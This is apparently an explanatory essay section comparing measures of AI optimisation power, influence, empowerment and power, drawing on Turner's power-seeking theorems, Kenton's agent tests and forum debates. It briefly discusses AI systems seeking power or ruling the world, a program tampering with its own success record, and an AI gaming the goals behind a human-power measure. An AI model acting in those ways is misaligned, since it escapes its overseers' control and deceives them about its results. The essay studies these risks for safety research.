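A system may have acquired its skill by using resources it already had. In *Modeling intelligence as a project-specific factor of production*, an AI divides its optimisation power between improving its software and earning more hardware. Both make it more intelligent, which gives it more optimisation power to divide in the next round. If the two exponents in the Cobb–Douglas function add up to 1, its intelligence grows exponentially, and if they add up to more than 1, it becomes infinite in a finite time. After a few rounds, earlier hardware has contributed to the software and earlier software to the hardware.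 An observer can still run today's software on a different computer to see what it contributes now, but there is no good way to divide the credit for the whole history between software and hardware.

### Choosing a plan and carrying it out

Michael Aird separates intelligence from other advantages differently in *“Intelligence” vs. other capabilities and resources*. He starts from a definition by the AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, in which intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. A billion dollars would greatly increase Aird's ability to achieve goals without making him more intelligent. Physical strength, attractiveness, charisma and friends in high places can also help people achieve their goals.

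Aird suggests that intelligence helps an agent choose plans that serve its values as well as carry them out, while advantages such as wealth and position mainly help with carrying them out. For example, someone who wants to protect humanity from extinction may be working on a useless project. Becoming better informed might lead them to drop it, while a billion dollars might only help them pursue it on a larger scale.

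A commenter objected that Legg and Hutter's measure already excludes wealth. It rates an algorithm by its average performance across every environment that a computer could simulate, and only the algorithm's way of reasoning stays the same in all of them. A billion dollars is a fact about one environment. Aird answered that the informal definition requires only a wide range of environments, and a billion dollars would have helped almost anyone between 1900 and 2020. Knowing when US presidents were born and died would help in fewer situations, yet people usually count factual knowledge as part of intelligence. Aird also thought that charisma and strength belong to a person as much as intelligence does. The commenter accepted that one algorithm could have better social skills than another, but not that it could be physically stronger.

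The commenter's line is easier to draw for software than for people. If someone copies an AI to another computer, its planning ability and social skills go with it, while its bank account, robots and legal permissions stay behind. Passwords and trust are harder to classify. A password in the AI's memory goes with the copy, although its value lies in the access it gives, and people's trust may follow the copy if it keeps a familiar name.

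Aird's test works well for the password, since knowing it helps the AI carry out a plan but is little help in choosing one. The test works less well for money, which can pay for advisers who choose better plans. Aird treats this as using one kind of advantage to obtain another. That is reasonable when someone pays for a course and learns from it. But a billionaire who follows the advice of hired experts without understanding it is no more intelligent than before, even though the billionaire and the experts together choose good plans.

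### Who ends up ruling

Some forum writers think the measure should combine skill with means. One commenter on *How to measure optimisation power* proposed putting several optimisers in a room and seeing which is left at the end. A fuller version of the idea puts two agents with incompatible goals into the same world, and the one that reliably gets its way has the greater optimisation power. The writer who proposed this version concluded that optimisation power decides who rules the world, and is therefore what we should care about. An agent can gain more of it just by acquiring money or hardware, while intelligence is the ability to turn such resources into optimisation power. Yudkowsky accepted part of this in 2008. He expected the wealthier of two equally intelligent sides to win most contests, and thought optimisation power was the right term for raw impact.

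The proposal assumes that such contests would produce a consistent ranking. Another commenter pointed out that A might beat B, B might beat C, and C might beat A, in which case no single score could predict every result. The outcome also depends on what each side is trying to do, since keeping a good safe shut is easier than opening it. The commenter suggested testing each agent in a standard set of environments instead, but whoever designs the tests has to decide what money, tools and authority the agents start with.

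Who wins matters more than who is cleverer. But if optimisation power means whatever decides the contest, then "the AI with the most optimisation power will rule" is true by definition and can't help anyone predict the winner. To make a prediction, we have to find out how well the AI plans and, separately, what resources and influence it has or could get. Its developers can test its planning before they release it. Its resources and influence will also depend on which customers give it access to their accounts, what the law lets it sign, and whether people follow its advice.

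## How are influence and power defined and measured?

Developers can test how well an AI plans, but measuring its influence or power requires other tests. To measure influence, we can change what the system does, keep everything else the same, and see how much the probabilities of the outcomes change. Power is harder to measure because it includes things a system could do but never does. The proposed measures of power differ mainly in whether they refer to goals and, if so, which ones.

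### A mouse on ice

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) gives a simple example. A mouse stands on the middle square of three and chooses to go left or right. The floor is icy, so the mouse has a 75% chance of reaching the square it chose and a 25% chance of slipping into the opposite one. Some cheese has a 90% chance of being on the right and a 10% chance of being on the left.

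If the mouse chooses right, its chance of getting the cheese is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1, or 70%. If it chooses left, the chance is 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.1, or 30%. The choice shifts the chance of getting the cheese by 40 percentage points and the chance of ending up on the right by 50, but it has no influence on where the cheese is.

To measure influence, we have to intervene, because observation alone can mislead us. Suppose a mouse can smell cheese and usually heads towards it. An observer would find the cheese on the right more often when the mouse goes right, but pushing the mouse to the right wouldn't move the cheese. Kenton and colleagues therefore define causal links by intervention. One variable directly influences another if setting the first to different values, with everything else fixed, changes the probabilities of the second.

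How much influence an AI has depends on which actions we compare and which outcome we measure, so a claim that it "has a lot of influence" is incomplete unless it specifies both. An AI that runs a company's advertising might barely affect sales by choosing one slogan over another, but it could halve them by cancelling the campaign. The choice of slogan may still matter a great deal to someone who wrote one of the slogans.

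### Incidental and directed influence

A clockwork mouse that always rolls right would also get the cheese 70% of the time, and making it roll left would also lower its chances by 40 percentage points. It therefore has exactly as much influence on the outcome as the real mouse, even though it isn't trying to get the cheese.

We can tell the two mice apart by changing the effects of their actions. Suppose we move the cheese so that it is on the left 90% of the time, and give both mice enough trials to learn this. The real mouse starts going left and still gets the cheese 70% of the time. The clockwork mouse keeps rolling right, and its success rate drops to 30%. Kenton and colleagues describe the clockwork mouse's kind of influence as incidental, and contrast it with the more directed influence of a system that adapts. They define an agent as, roughly, a system that would change its policy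 if its actions influenced the world in a different way.

Similar experiments can distinguish what the mouse wants from what it uses to get it. If the ice becomes so slippery that the mouse slips the wrong way 75% of the time, it will learn to choose left in order to end up on the right. If we then hand out cheese at random, regardless of where the mouse is standing, a mouse that only wanted cheese would stop adjusting to changes in the ice, because its position no longer matters, while one that liked the right-hand square for its own sake would carry on.

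The adaptation test is stricter than Flint's disturbance test. A thermostat passes Flint's test but fails the adaptation test. If someone rewires the heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat will still switch it on when the room is cold, making the room even colder. Kenton and colleagues conclude that the thermostat alone is not an agent, but that the thermostat and its designers together are, because the designers would have built it differently if they had known about the change. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe also fails the adaptation test, since it wouldn't grow if the pipe were wider.

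They apply the same reasoning to AI systems trained by trial and error. The training process counts as an agent because it would produce a different policy in a different environment, but the finished policy generally doesn't count as one, since it no longer learns. This is reasonable for a program with a fixed set of responses to a video game. It fits less well with a language model that stops using a command after reading in its instructions that the command now deletes files instead of copying them. That model has adapted to a change in the effects of its actions without further training.

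Kenton and colleagues also doubt that Flint's suggestion about redirecting a system can identify the agent within it, because intervening on almost any part of a system changes the probabilities of the outcomes. They instead look for the part whose behaviour changes because its effects have changed. This test is demanding, since the tester has to be able to alter the consequences of the system's actions and make the system aware of the alteration. The proof that the test finds all the agents, and nothing else, also assumes that agents always respond in the best possible way. The test could therefore miss an agent that failed to take advantage of the change.

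The test doesn't measure how much influence there is, either. A mouse that adapts perfectly still affects only a piece of cheese.

### Empowerment: potential influence without a goal

Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005), in *Empowerment*, proposed a measure of how much an agent could influence its surroundings, whatever it wants. Empowerment treats the link between an agent's actions and its later observations as a communication channel, like a telephone line. It is the channel's capacity, the largest amount of information that the agent could send through the world to its own sensors:

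empowerment = max I(A; S).

Here A is the agent's action and S is what it later observes. I(A; S) is their mutual information, the average number of bits that the observation gives about the action. The maximum is over all the ways the agent might choose its actions, including at random.

Suppose an agent has two buttons, one that turns a lamp on and one that turns it off. The lamp's state shows which button the agent pressed, so the agent's empowerment is log₂ 2, or 1 bit. If both buttons turn the lamp on, its empowerment is 0. In general, an agent that can reliably bring about any of N distinguishable states has log₂ N bits of empowerment.

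Unreliable actions count for less. The mouse on ice also has two actions, but its position is only a noisy sign of its choice. Its empowerment over its position is

1 + 0.75 log₂ 0.75 + 0.25 log₂ 0.25,

or about 0.19 bits. If the mouse were equally likely to slip either way, it would have 0 bits. If it always slipped in the opposite direction, it would have a full bit again, because its position would reveal its choice perfectly. It doesn't matter to the calculation whether the mouse has realised that it must choose left to go right.

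Empowerment measures only potential influence. A mouse that always goes right sends no information, because its choice is predictable, but its empowerment is still 0.19 bits. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment – an Introduction*, stress that an agent seeking empowerment calculates how it could affect the world and doesn't need to exercise that potential. They also point out that the measure covers only influence the agent can perceive. If the lamp is in another room, where the agent can't see it, both buttons give the agent 0 bits of empowerment, though they still control the lamp.

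*Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) describes empowerment as a property of the connection between an agent and its environment. Its value depends on the agent's body and sensors, how far ahead we look, how finely we distinguish observations, and how much energy the agent's actions use. The same program could therefore have very different empowerment in a robot and in a chat window, which makes empowerment closer to a measure of an agent's position than of its skill.

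Measuring empowerment at a single time can hide real differences in how much agents can choose. Suppose Ann and Ben can each spend Saturday at the beach or in the hills. On Sunday, Ann has to stay where she is, but Ben can choose again. If we look only at where they are on Saturday, or only at where they are on Sunday, each has 1 bit of empowerment. But Ben can choose among four weekends and Ann between only two. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) criticises empowerment with an abstract case of this kind. It also describes an environment in which an agent's empowerment depends on whether we look an odd or an even number of steps ahead, so it never settles on a long-run value.

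Measuring empowerment over the whole sequence of states fixes Ann and Ben's case by giving Ann 1 bit and Ben 2. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) uses this version but shows that it has a more serious problem. In the paper's example, a person has four possible goals and three turns to act. An AI assistant can connect the person's controls either to a board of seven switches unrelated to the goals or to the machinery that achieves the goals.

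With the board, the person can flip one switch or none on each turn, which gives eight options a turn and 8³ = 512 possible sequences over three turns, or 9 bits. With the machinery, the person can achieve one of the four goals on one of the three turns, or do nothing, which gives 13 possible sequences, or about 3.7 bits. An assistant that maximised the person's empowerment would therefore provide the useless board, leaving the person unable to achieve any of the goals.

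### POWER: the average of the best prospects

Turner and colleagues brought goals back into the definition without assuming that anyone knows which goal the agent has. Their measure, which they write in capitals as POWER, averages over many possible goals. A reward function represents each goal by giving a number to every state of the world. For each reward function, they calculate how well the agent could do from its current state if it always acted in the best possible way. POWER is the average of these results, adjusted as follows:

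POWER(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × average of [V*(s) − R(s)].

R(s) is the reward for being in state s, and V*(s) is the most total reward the agent could collect from s onwards. The discount rate γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent is already in s and can't change that. The fraction at the front scales the total to the size of a single reward, since otherwise it would tend to grow without limit as γ approached 1.

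For example, suppose an agent in a corridor can go through the left door into a lobby with one room off it, or through the right door into a lobby with three rooms. From either lobby it must enter a room, where it stays for good. If the best room it can reach has reward m, the agent collects m on every later step, so V*(s) − R(s) is γm/(1 − γ). Multiplying by (1 − γ)/γ gives m. The POWER of a lobby is therefore the average reward of its best room.

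Suppose the reward for each room is equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1, independently of the others. The best of k such numbers averages k/(k + 1). The left lobby, which leads to one room, therefore has a POWER of 1/2, and the right lobby, which leads to three, has a POWER of 3/4. An agent gains more POWER by going right because having more rooms to choose from makes it more likely that one will suit the agent, whatever it turns out to want.

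Which lobby has more POWER depends on the distribution of reward functions. If the rewards for the three rooms on the right can't exceed 0.5, the best of them averages only 0.375, and the left lobby has more POWER. If the agent is certain to want only the left-hand room, the left lobby has the maximum POWER of 1 and the right lobby has none. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that even a state the agent can never leave has maximal POWER under some distribution.

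Turner and colleagues address this by shuffling the rewards among the states and counting how many of the shuffled versions favour each option. If one of the four rooms has a reward of 1 and the others have 0, there are four versions, of which three favour the right lobby and one favours the left. They prove that if a state's options include a copy of another state's options, at least as many versions favour the first state as the second. But this count gives every version equal weight, and they note that some may be much more likely than others to be the goal of a real system. They prove separate theorems about whether having more POWER makes an option attractive to most agents.

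POWER also assumes that the agent can find the best course of action. Turner and colleagues point out that this can give strange results. For example, any given person could pick the winning lottery ticket through some sequence of actions, but it seems wrong to say that they have the power to win.

A second version of POWER deals with this by using the best policy the agent actually knows. Suppose a left turn leads to two possible endings that are easy to find, while a right turn leads to three. Two of the endings on the right each require one particular action out of an enormous number, and every other action leads to the third. With rewards spread evenly between 0 and 1 as before, a perfect agent has a POWER of 2/3 on the left and 3/4 on the right. An agent that hasn't found the two special actions also has 2/3 on the left but only 1/2 on the right, so the left turn gives it more power.

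The original version of POWER assumes that every agent is perfectly skilled, so any difference in POWER between two systems comes from their situations, such as the budgets a tester gives them. The adjusted version can rise because the agent has moved to a better position or because it has learned something. It therefore gives a more realistic estimate of what a system could do, but is less useful for separating skill from position.

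### Power as a longer list of possible futures

Tarsney compares what agents can bring about, which avoids having to choose a distribution of goals. Each strategy open to an agent produces what he calls a lottery, a set of probabilities for the possible final outcomes. One situation gives at least as much power as another if it makes available every lottery that the other does, and strictly more if it also makes available some that the other doesn't. A traveller who can afford a ticket to either Rome or Oslo has more power in this sense than one who can afford only Oslo.

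Tarsney's second, stricter definition requires the set of lotteries to expand in every direction. Suppose a candidate's campaign fund could raise the chance of any one of three policies to 50%, leaving 25% for each of the others. A larger fund could raise that chance to 80%, leaving 10% for each of the others. The larger fund gives the candidate more power under this definition because it could make whichever policy the candidate favoured more likely.

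Neither definition can be used to compare a traveller who can go only to Paris with one who can go to Rome or Oslo, because neither list of destinations contains the other. Tarsney therefore lets us swap the names of outcomes before comparing the lists. If we swap "Paris" and "Rome", the first traveller's list becomes part of the second's, so the second traveller has more power. His third definition applies this idea to simple inclusion, and his fourth to expansion in every direction.

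Even with these additions, many situations still cannot be ranked. Tarsney proves this with a case that we can restate as an appointment. Four candidates are up for a post. One official can strike out a candidate, which leaves each of the other three with a 1/3 chance. Another official can promote a candidate, who then has a 1/2 chance while the others have 1/6 each.

Which official has more power depends on what the official wants. For someone who dreads one candidate and likes the other three equally, a veto guarantees an acceptable result, while promotion leaves a 1/6 chance that the dreaded candidate is appointed. Someone who cares only about getting one favourite appointed does better with promotion, which gives a 1/2 chance, than with a veto, which gives 1/3.

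Tarsney considers forcing an answer by taking the highest probability the agent could give each possible set of outcomes and averaging these probabilities. The average is about 65% for both officials, so this measure treats them as exactly equal. But most people with a stake in the appointment would have a clear preference between the veto and the promotion. More generally, Tarsney proves that without further information about agents' goals, no complete ranking by power can always identify the option that an agent is at least as likely to choose.

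This difficulty doesn't arise for absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome for certain, because it includes every lottery. Several people can have absolute power at once. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza who all prefer mushrooms and green peppers but would go along with any other suggestion. Each friend could get any pizza, so each has absolute power over the order. That power depends on how the others are disposed to respond, so each friend would have less of it if one of the others started to insist.

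### Power over what people care about

By all these measures, an agent could gain power by controlling things that matter to nobody. In *Robustness and Resource Control*, Levinstein and Rushing (2023) distinguish three notions of power that arguments about AI tend to conflate. Only one of the three excludes such cases.

Resource control power is the ability to allocate or withhold resources that matter to humanity, including by directing what other people do. The President of the United States has a great deal of it. Controlling all the iron on Earth would count, but controlling one of Jupiter's moons would not, even if the moon were very useful to the agent. Control can range from potential to actual. Someone who could become king of the world but declines still has power, though less than the actual king, who can direct resources more easily.

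Goal robust power is being in a position to achieve a particular goal even if things go wrong. Suppose two people are taking a bus to the airport, and only one can afford a taxi. If the bus breaks down, that person can still catch the flight. What gives an agent this kind of power depends on its goal and its abilities. Money is little help to someone who wants to become a Catholic monk, and a car is a more reliable way to get to work for someone who can drive.

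Goal agnostic power is being in a position to achieve many different goals, which is close to what Turner and colleagues measure. Levinstein and Rushing define it relative to an observer. An agent has this power if it is likely to get what it wants, given how probable the observer considers each possible goal. Two observers with different expectations about an AI's goals could therefore disagree about how powerful it is even if they agree about everything it can do.

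The presidency shows how these notions differ. It gives enormous control over resources, but it would hinder someone who wanted to play professional baseball or avoid the press. Levinstein and Rushing note that the overwhelming majority of people would take an easy $10 million, while many would actively avoid becoming president. They regard resource control as the main concern for human survival, but think it is much easier to predict that an AI will seek goal robust power. How closely goal robust power is linked to resource control depends on the AI's goals and the means available to it.

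Counting only resources that matter to people is a useful correction to the formal measures. An AI that can arrange a billion pebbles in any order has a huge number of possible futures, but nobody's life depends on how the pebbles are arranged. But the restriction requires a judgement about which resources matter, and Levinstein and Rushing don't offer a way to add them up.

### The power people keep

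Some recent work measures the power of people who live alongside AI systems. Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, proposed a measure based on how many goals a person could achieve, given what they know and how well they make decisions. They developed it further in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026), where a person's individual power is

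I = log₂ (C₁^ζ + C₂^ζ + … ).

Each term corresponds to one goal the person might have. C is the probability that they would achieve that goal if they pursued it, reduced if success would take a long time. Someone who can choose among k goals and be sure of success has log₂ k bits of power, just as an agent with k distinguishable outcomes has log₂ k bits of empowerment.

Raising the exponent ζ gives more weight to reliability. Suppose one person can choose between two certain outcomes, and another can choose between two coin tosses whose four possible results are all different. If ζ is 1, both get 1 bit. With Heitzig and Potham's preferred value of 2, the certain outcomes are still worth 1 bit, but the coin tosses are worth log₂(4 × (1/2)²) = 0 bits. Empowerment is 1 bit in both cases, because the result always reveals which option the person chose.

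Unlike empowerment, individual power depends on what people understand. Suppose a machine has four buttons that produce four different things. If the buttons have labels, a person can get whichever thing they want, so they have 2 bits of power. If the labels are missing and the person can only guess, each goal has a 1/4 chance of success, and the 2025 formula gives their power as log₂ (4 × 1/16), or −2 bits. Their empowerment is 2 bits with or without labels. Heitzig and Potham's measure gives an AI a reason to label its buttons and make reliable commitments, as they intended.

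Ruiz-Serra and colleagues compare individual power with empowerment using a third quantity, goal revelation, which is how much an observer could learn about a person's goal by watching what happens. They prove that goal revelation can't exceed empowerment, and that high individual power guarantees a certain amount of goal revelation if no course of events would satisfy more than one of the goals. But high empowerment doesn't guarantee high goal revelation, as the board of useless switches shows, and high goal revelation doesn't guarantee high individual power.

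Outcomes can reveal what a person wants even if the person lacks the power to get it. Suppose a drinks machine has a tea button and a coffee button, each of which works 90% of the time and otherwise produces nothing. An observer who sees what comes out learns 0.9 bits on average about what the customer wanted. If someone swaps the wires and the observer knows about it, the observer still learns 0.9 bits on average, but the customer's chance of getting the right drink falls from 90% to zero until the customer works out what has happened.

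The measures also give different results in examples that weren't designed to make them differ. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues simulated 1,000 random environments with 50 states each and identified the state where an agent would score highest on each measure. Empowerment and goal revelation were highest in the same state in 58% of the environments. For goal revelation and individual power, the figure was only 42%.

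Measuring individual power requires a list of possible goals and a model of how people behave, and a mistake in either would affect the result. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues warn that an AI told to maximise individual power could game the choice of goals. The formula does not require the agent to be human, so we could also apply it to an AI by estimating how often the AI would succeed at each of a range of goals with its present tools and permissions. The result would depend on both the AI's skill and its position.

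### Narrowing the future and controlling how it narrows

A participant in a forum discussion complained that the term "optimisation power" blurs the difference between how much something narrows the range of possible futures and how much it can control that narrowing. The complaint is justified, as an example with two paint machines shows.

Suppose a car coming off a production line is equally likely by default to be any of eight colours, and red ranks highest in order of preference. One machine can only spray cars red. Another can spray any of the eight colours, but always sprays red. Both machines reduce eight possibilities to one, so they score 3 bits on Yudkowsky's measure. The all-red machine has 0 bits of empowerment because only one action is available to it, while the eight-colour machine has 3 bits. If the eight-colour machine started spraying colours at random, it would no longer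 narrow the range of outcomes, but its empowerment would still be 3 bits.

Someone who only saw the red cars couldn't tell which machine had painted them. A record of what an AI has done can likewise show how far it has steered events, but it may reveal little about what else the AI could have done. To estimate that, we need to know its options and what would follow from each. The measures differ in what else they require:

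| Measure | A goal? | A default? | A set of options? | Actual behaviour? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimisation power in bits | Yes, a ranking of outcomes | Yes | No | Yes, the outcome achieved |
| Causal influence | No | An action to compare with | At least two actions | No |
| Directed influence | No, though the test can reveal one | No, but the effects of actions must change | Yes | Yes, before and after the change |
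| Empowerment | No | No | Yes | No |
| POWER | Many possible goals, with a probability for each | No | Yes | No, it assumes the best possible choices |
| Power by inclusion | No | No | Yes, all attainable lotteries | No |
| Individual human power | A list of possible goals | No | Yes | A model of how the person would pursue each goal |

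## Can a system have much of one and little of the others?

The measures depend on different things, so one system can rate highly on some and poorly on others. A panel with three switches is small enough for us to calculate several of the measures exactly. The example is invented, so it shows what is possible, not what real AI systems are like.

### Three switches

Each switch is up or down, which gives 2³ = 8 possible states, all equally likely by default. Suppose up is better than down for every switch, but the first switch matters more than the other two together, and the second matters more than the third. The best state is then up-up-up, followed by up-up-down, up-down-up and so on, with down-down-down last.

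Carla controls all three switches and always chooses the best state, so she scores 3 bits. A random state would average 1.09 bits, so her gain is 1.91 bits. She could have put the panel in any of the eight states, so her empowerment is also 3 bits.

Dan controls the same three switches but sets them by tossing coins. He has as much empowerment as Carla, since he could choose any state. But his average score is 1.09 bits, exactly the default, so he gains nothing.

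Erin controls only the first switch and always sets it to up. The result is equally likely to be any of the top four states, which score 3, 2, 1.42 and 1 bits. Her average is 1.85, a gain of 0.77. Femi controls only the third switch and also sets it to up, so the result is the state ranked first, third, fifth or seventh. Femi's average is 1.32, a gain of 0.23. Erin and Femi each have 1 bit of empowerment, but Erin gains more than three times as much because her switch matters more to the ranking.

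To estimate their power when we don't know their goals, we can replace the ranking with a random reward between 0 and 1 for each state. Someone with all three switches can secure the best of eight rewards, which averages 0.89. Someone with one switch can only choose between two groups of four states, and the better group has an average reward of about 0.58. Someone with no switches averages 0.5.

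| | Average score (bits) | Gain (bits) | Empowerment (bits) | Average best reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carla: three switches, set well | 3 | 1.91 | 3 | 0.89 |
| Dan: three switches, set at random | 1.09 | 0 | 3 | 0.89 |
| Erin: first switch, set well | 1.85 | 0.77 | 1 | 0.58 |
| Femi: third switch, set well | 1.32 | 0.23 | 1 | 0.58 |
| Nobody at the panel | 1.09 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |

Dan has much more power than Femi but steers less. The properties aren't completely independent, though. Nobody with only one switch can gain more than Erin does, because one switch can at most guarantee a state in the top half.

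These figures are the same whether the switches control three lamps in a hallway or three floodgates above a town. So we can't infer large effects from strong optimisation without knowing what the outcomes are.

### A wing in a simulator

Users of the forum LessWrong argued about this step in the comments on *Evidence for the orthogonality thesis*, a post asking for arguments that a very intelligent AI could have almost any goal. One commenter suggested calling such a machine an "outcome pump" instead of an AI, and Paul Crowley suggested "a really powerful optimization process". They meant the new names to stop people from assuming that a machine must think like a human to be dangerous.

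Another participant objected that people who used the name were assuming what they had to prove, and compared this to settling whether the Moon is made of Gouda by renaming it the "Giant Heavenly Gouda Ball". Someone replied that people can introduce a concept without claiming that anything fits it, and that "intelligence" has misleading associations of its own.

A user called TheOtherDave preferred "optimiser" for a different reason. TheOtherDave was fairly confident that all intelligences are optimisers, but not that all optimisers are intelligences, and thought many claims about intelligence were really about optimisers in general.

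Another user, Dmytry, thought the word encouraged a mistake. Because a program can improve an aeroplane wing by running a vast number of trials in a fluid simulator, people imagine one that improves real wings just as powerfully. That program couldn't run so many trials on real wings. It would have to build a model of the world, connect the model's symbols to real things, search for a plan within the model, and then get the wing built.

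Suppose the wing's shape depends on 40 yes-or-no choices, and the program finds the best of the roughly one trillion possible shapes. If the default is a random shape, the program scores 40 bits. If the design stays on a disk that nobody reads, no aircraft flies differently, so the program's gain over real wings is zero.

If engineers build the wing, the program affects the world through them. A similar case came up in the same thread, where one commenter suggested that Jesus had exerted more optimisation pressure than anyone else. Another replied that Paul of Tarsus deserved most of the credit. A third proposed asking what the person who carried out the ideas would have done without the person who stated them. By this test, the program's share of the credit depends on how much worse the engineers' wing would have been without it.

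TheOtherDave agreed that it was useful to distinguish systems that work through a model of the world from those that don't. But TheOtherDave used "optimiser" for a class that included harmless things, things that weren't artificial and things that might not be intelligent, so using the word didn't mean assuming that AI was frightening. TheOtherDave also denied having defined intelligence as changing the environment to reach a predetermined result, and asked what observable behaviour would show that an unknown object was intelligent, whether it was mould in a fridge, a neighbour's child, a pile of rocks or a computer program.

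Dmytry replied that the object could optimise something powerfully and still be only a thermostat with a powerful heater and cooler and a PID controller. A PID controller is a common device that responds to the present error, the accumulated error and how fast the error is changing. If we replace a thermostat's small heater with a huge one, it can keep the room at 20 degrees with every window open, but its decisions are no cleverer. Dmytry instead defined intelligence as the ability to solve problems by choosing a good course of action from an enormous number of possibilities.

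To check this, TheOtherDave offered the summary that "optimisation process" suggests an effect on the environment, whereas "intelligence" doesn't. Dmytry thought the summary left out some context and suspected it was a debating tactic. TheOtherDave said it was an honest attempt to understand, and eventually ended the conversation.

Dmytry's last examples were two imaginary bricks made of computing material. One contains a simulated society that has decided the outside world doesn't exist. The other is plotting to take over the world but content to wait a million years. TheOtherDave agreed that operations inside a box that affect nothing outside it are of doubtful relevance to the outside world, but couldn't see how this answered the original question.

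TheOtherDave was right that a word can cover both thermostats and dangerous machines without implying that all of them have large effects. But Dmytry identified a gap in the inference from "really powerful optimiser" to an AI that transforms the world. Observing behaviour also may not be enough to tell which of the two bricks is dangerous, because neither has affected anything yet. Someone would have to look inside them or learn what each could do.

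Other commenters argued about whether optimisation inside a model would affect the world outside it. One described a program that uses an accurate map of the world to work out what each of its possible outputs would cause, then writes the best one to a register connected to machinery that changes the world. An opponent replied that the program might satisfy its goal more easily by putting one paperclip in a box of mirrors and declaring that there were infinitely many, or by altering the part of its memory that defines success. This would be strong optimisation with almost no effect on the world. The reply was that a program can tell a change in the world from a change in its own records if its designers specify the goal carefully enough. The size of the search's effects therefore depends on the program's goal and map as well as on the machinery.

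### Selection and control

The researcher Abram Demski describes the two kinds of optimisation behind this dispute in *Selection vs Control*. In selection, a system tries out candidates and picks one. Simulated annealing, for example, repeatedly constructs a possible solution and evaluates it. Testing one candidate doesn't change how good the others are, and only the final choice counts. The simplest kind of selection is a filter that accepts some things and rejects others.

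In control, a system acts as events unfold and gets only one attempt. A heat-seeking missile uses its sensors to steer, and each turn changes where it can go next. *Control vs Selection*, a later forum post, contrasts the missile with a device that can teleport someone to any point in space and back. Its user could find the target by selection, visiting different places until one was right.

Optimisation power is easier to measure for selection than for control, because we can compare the chosen candidate with a random one from the same list. A controller such as a guided missile follows only one path, so we have to decide which other paths it might have taken and how likely they were. Most of the difficulty in choosing a default distribution therefore concerns control. We may also have to infer the missile's goal.

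Demski arranges some examples roughly by how much they resemble agents. A bottle cap has no meaningful sensors or means of acting. A thermostat senses errors and corrects them, and a plant is like a very complicated thermostat, with no part that explicitly represents its goal. A guided missile may have a simple model of its target's position, but it probably steers by formula rather than by comparing plans. A chess program is also a controller, since every move in a game counts, but it chooses each move by searching through many possibilities.

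One influential definition counts a system as an optimiser only if it searches internally for options that score well on an explicit objective. This includes the chess program but not the plant. *Gradient descent doesn’t select for inner search* likewise uses "search" only for processes that compare candidates, and treats a process as more search-like the more candidates it evaluates. A thermostat is therefore hardly search-like at all.

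Demski warns against ignoring controllers that don't search. Such a system couldn't plan a betrayal in advance, but it might still optimise powerfully for something its developers didn't want. An AI that does little search might therefore still have large effects.

Many powerful controllers contain a search, so we can assess them as both selectors and controllers. A chess program is a good selector if it finds moves that score highly on its own evaluation, and a good controller if it wins. Demski compares confusing selection with control to confusing a map with its territory.

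Suppose Carla has a program set her switches, but the program's wiring diagram shows the first switch upside down. The program examines all eight states in its model and chooses up-up-up, which scores 3 bits there. The real panel goes to down-up-up, the fifth-best state, which scores only 0.68 bits, less than the 1.09 bits the program would average by choosing at random. It needs a better diagram rather than a harder search, because it has already found the best state in its model.

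*Unsuccessful agents*, a page by Dovetail, describes four environments that would stop even a true utility maximiser from optimising anything. The agent could have no inputs or outputs. It could observe a great deal but nothing relevant to its values. The world could be too different from any model the agent can form. Or someone could work out what the agent wants and do the opposite, as a saboteur would by reversing every switch that Carla sets.

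Dovetail would still call such a system an agent because of its internal structure, though it acknowledges that researchers who define agents by their behaviour might find the idea contradictory. The structural definition is useful for thinking about AI risk because an AI that achieves nothing while cut off from the world may achieve a lot once someone connects it, even with the same program.

Selection and control are hard to separate exactly. Demski considers defining selection by its perfect feedback, but chess programs search using rough estimates, and a thermostat with a perfect thermometer is still a controller. Selection could instead be defined as a process in which only the final result counts, and control as one in which every step counts. A gambler choosing between slot machines fits this definition of control, because every pull costs money even if the machines never change. But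 natural selection doesn't fit the definition of selection, because the results determine whether the creatures it tests live or die. An efficient search also involves control, since every test uses computing time and the program has to decide what to test next.

Demski suggests that selection and control may be two ways of analysing a system rather than two kinds of system. A reviewer of Demski's essay added that a system built in one way may be able to imitate a system built in another. The reviewer therefore considers the distinction more useful for thinking of new possibilities than for ruling any out.

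### Optimisers that try to change very little

Dmytry also gave the example of an agent that wants to achieve something while preserving the status quo and minimising its own impact. Dmytry argued that a smarter version with the same goals might change its surroundings less, because it could consider more plans and find one that served both goals better.

Suppose a robot gets 10 points for tidying a desk and loses 1 point for each object it moves. A slow robot compares ten plans and picks one that moves eight objects, which scores 2 points. A faster robot compares a thousand plans and finds one that moves only three objects, which scores 7. The faster robot has optimised more successfully by their shared standard, but it has changed the room less.

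Better search could also increase the robot's impact. If the robot gets 10 points for every desk it tidies, a faster robot might find a route around the whole office, tidy 20 desks, move 60 objects and collect 140 points. Better search reduces the robot's impact only if the goal and the available plans make a low-impact plan the best one.

Some AI safety researchers have tried to build this kind of restraint into AI systems. *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* (2017) describes a powerful AI that would make a few more paperclips, filter a few more messages or kill a few cancer cells, but otherwise avoid disruption. One proposal is to describe the universe with a huge number of varied, well-chosen variables and require the AI to have little effect on them. But an AI with too little impact would be useless, so the paper also discusses possible loopholes that would let the AI have a large effect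 of a specific, beneficial kind.

Penalising an agent for every change to its environment would backfire. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) explains that the agent would resist changes from any source, including natural processes and other agents. To keep a city exactly as it is, for example, it would have to stop people moving house and trees growing, which would take enormous influence even though the goal sounds modest.

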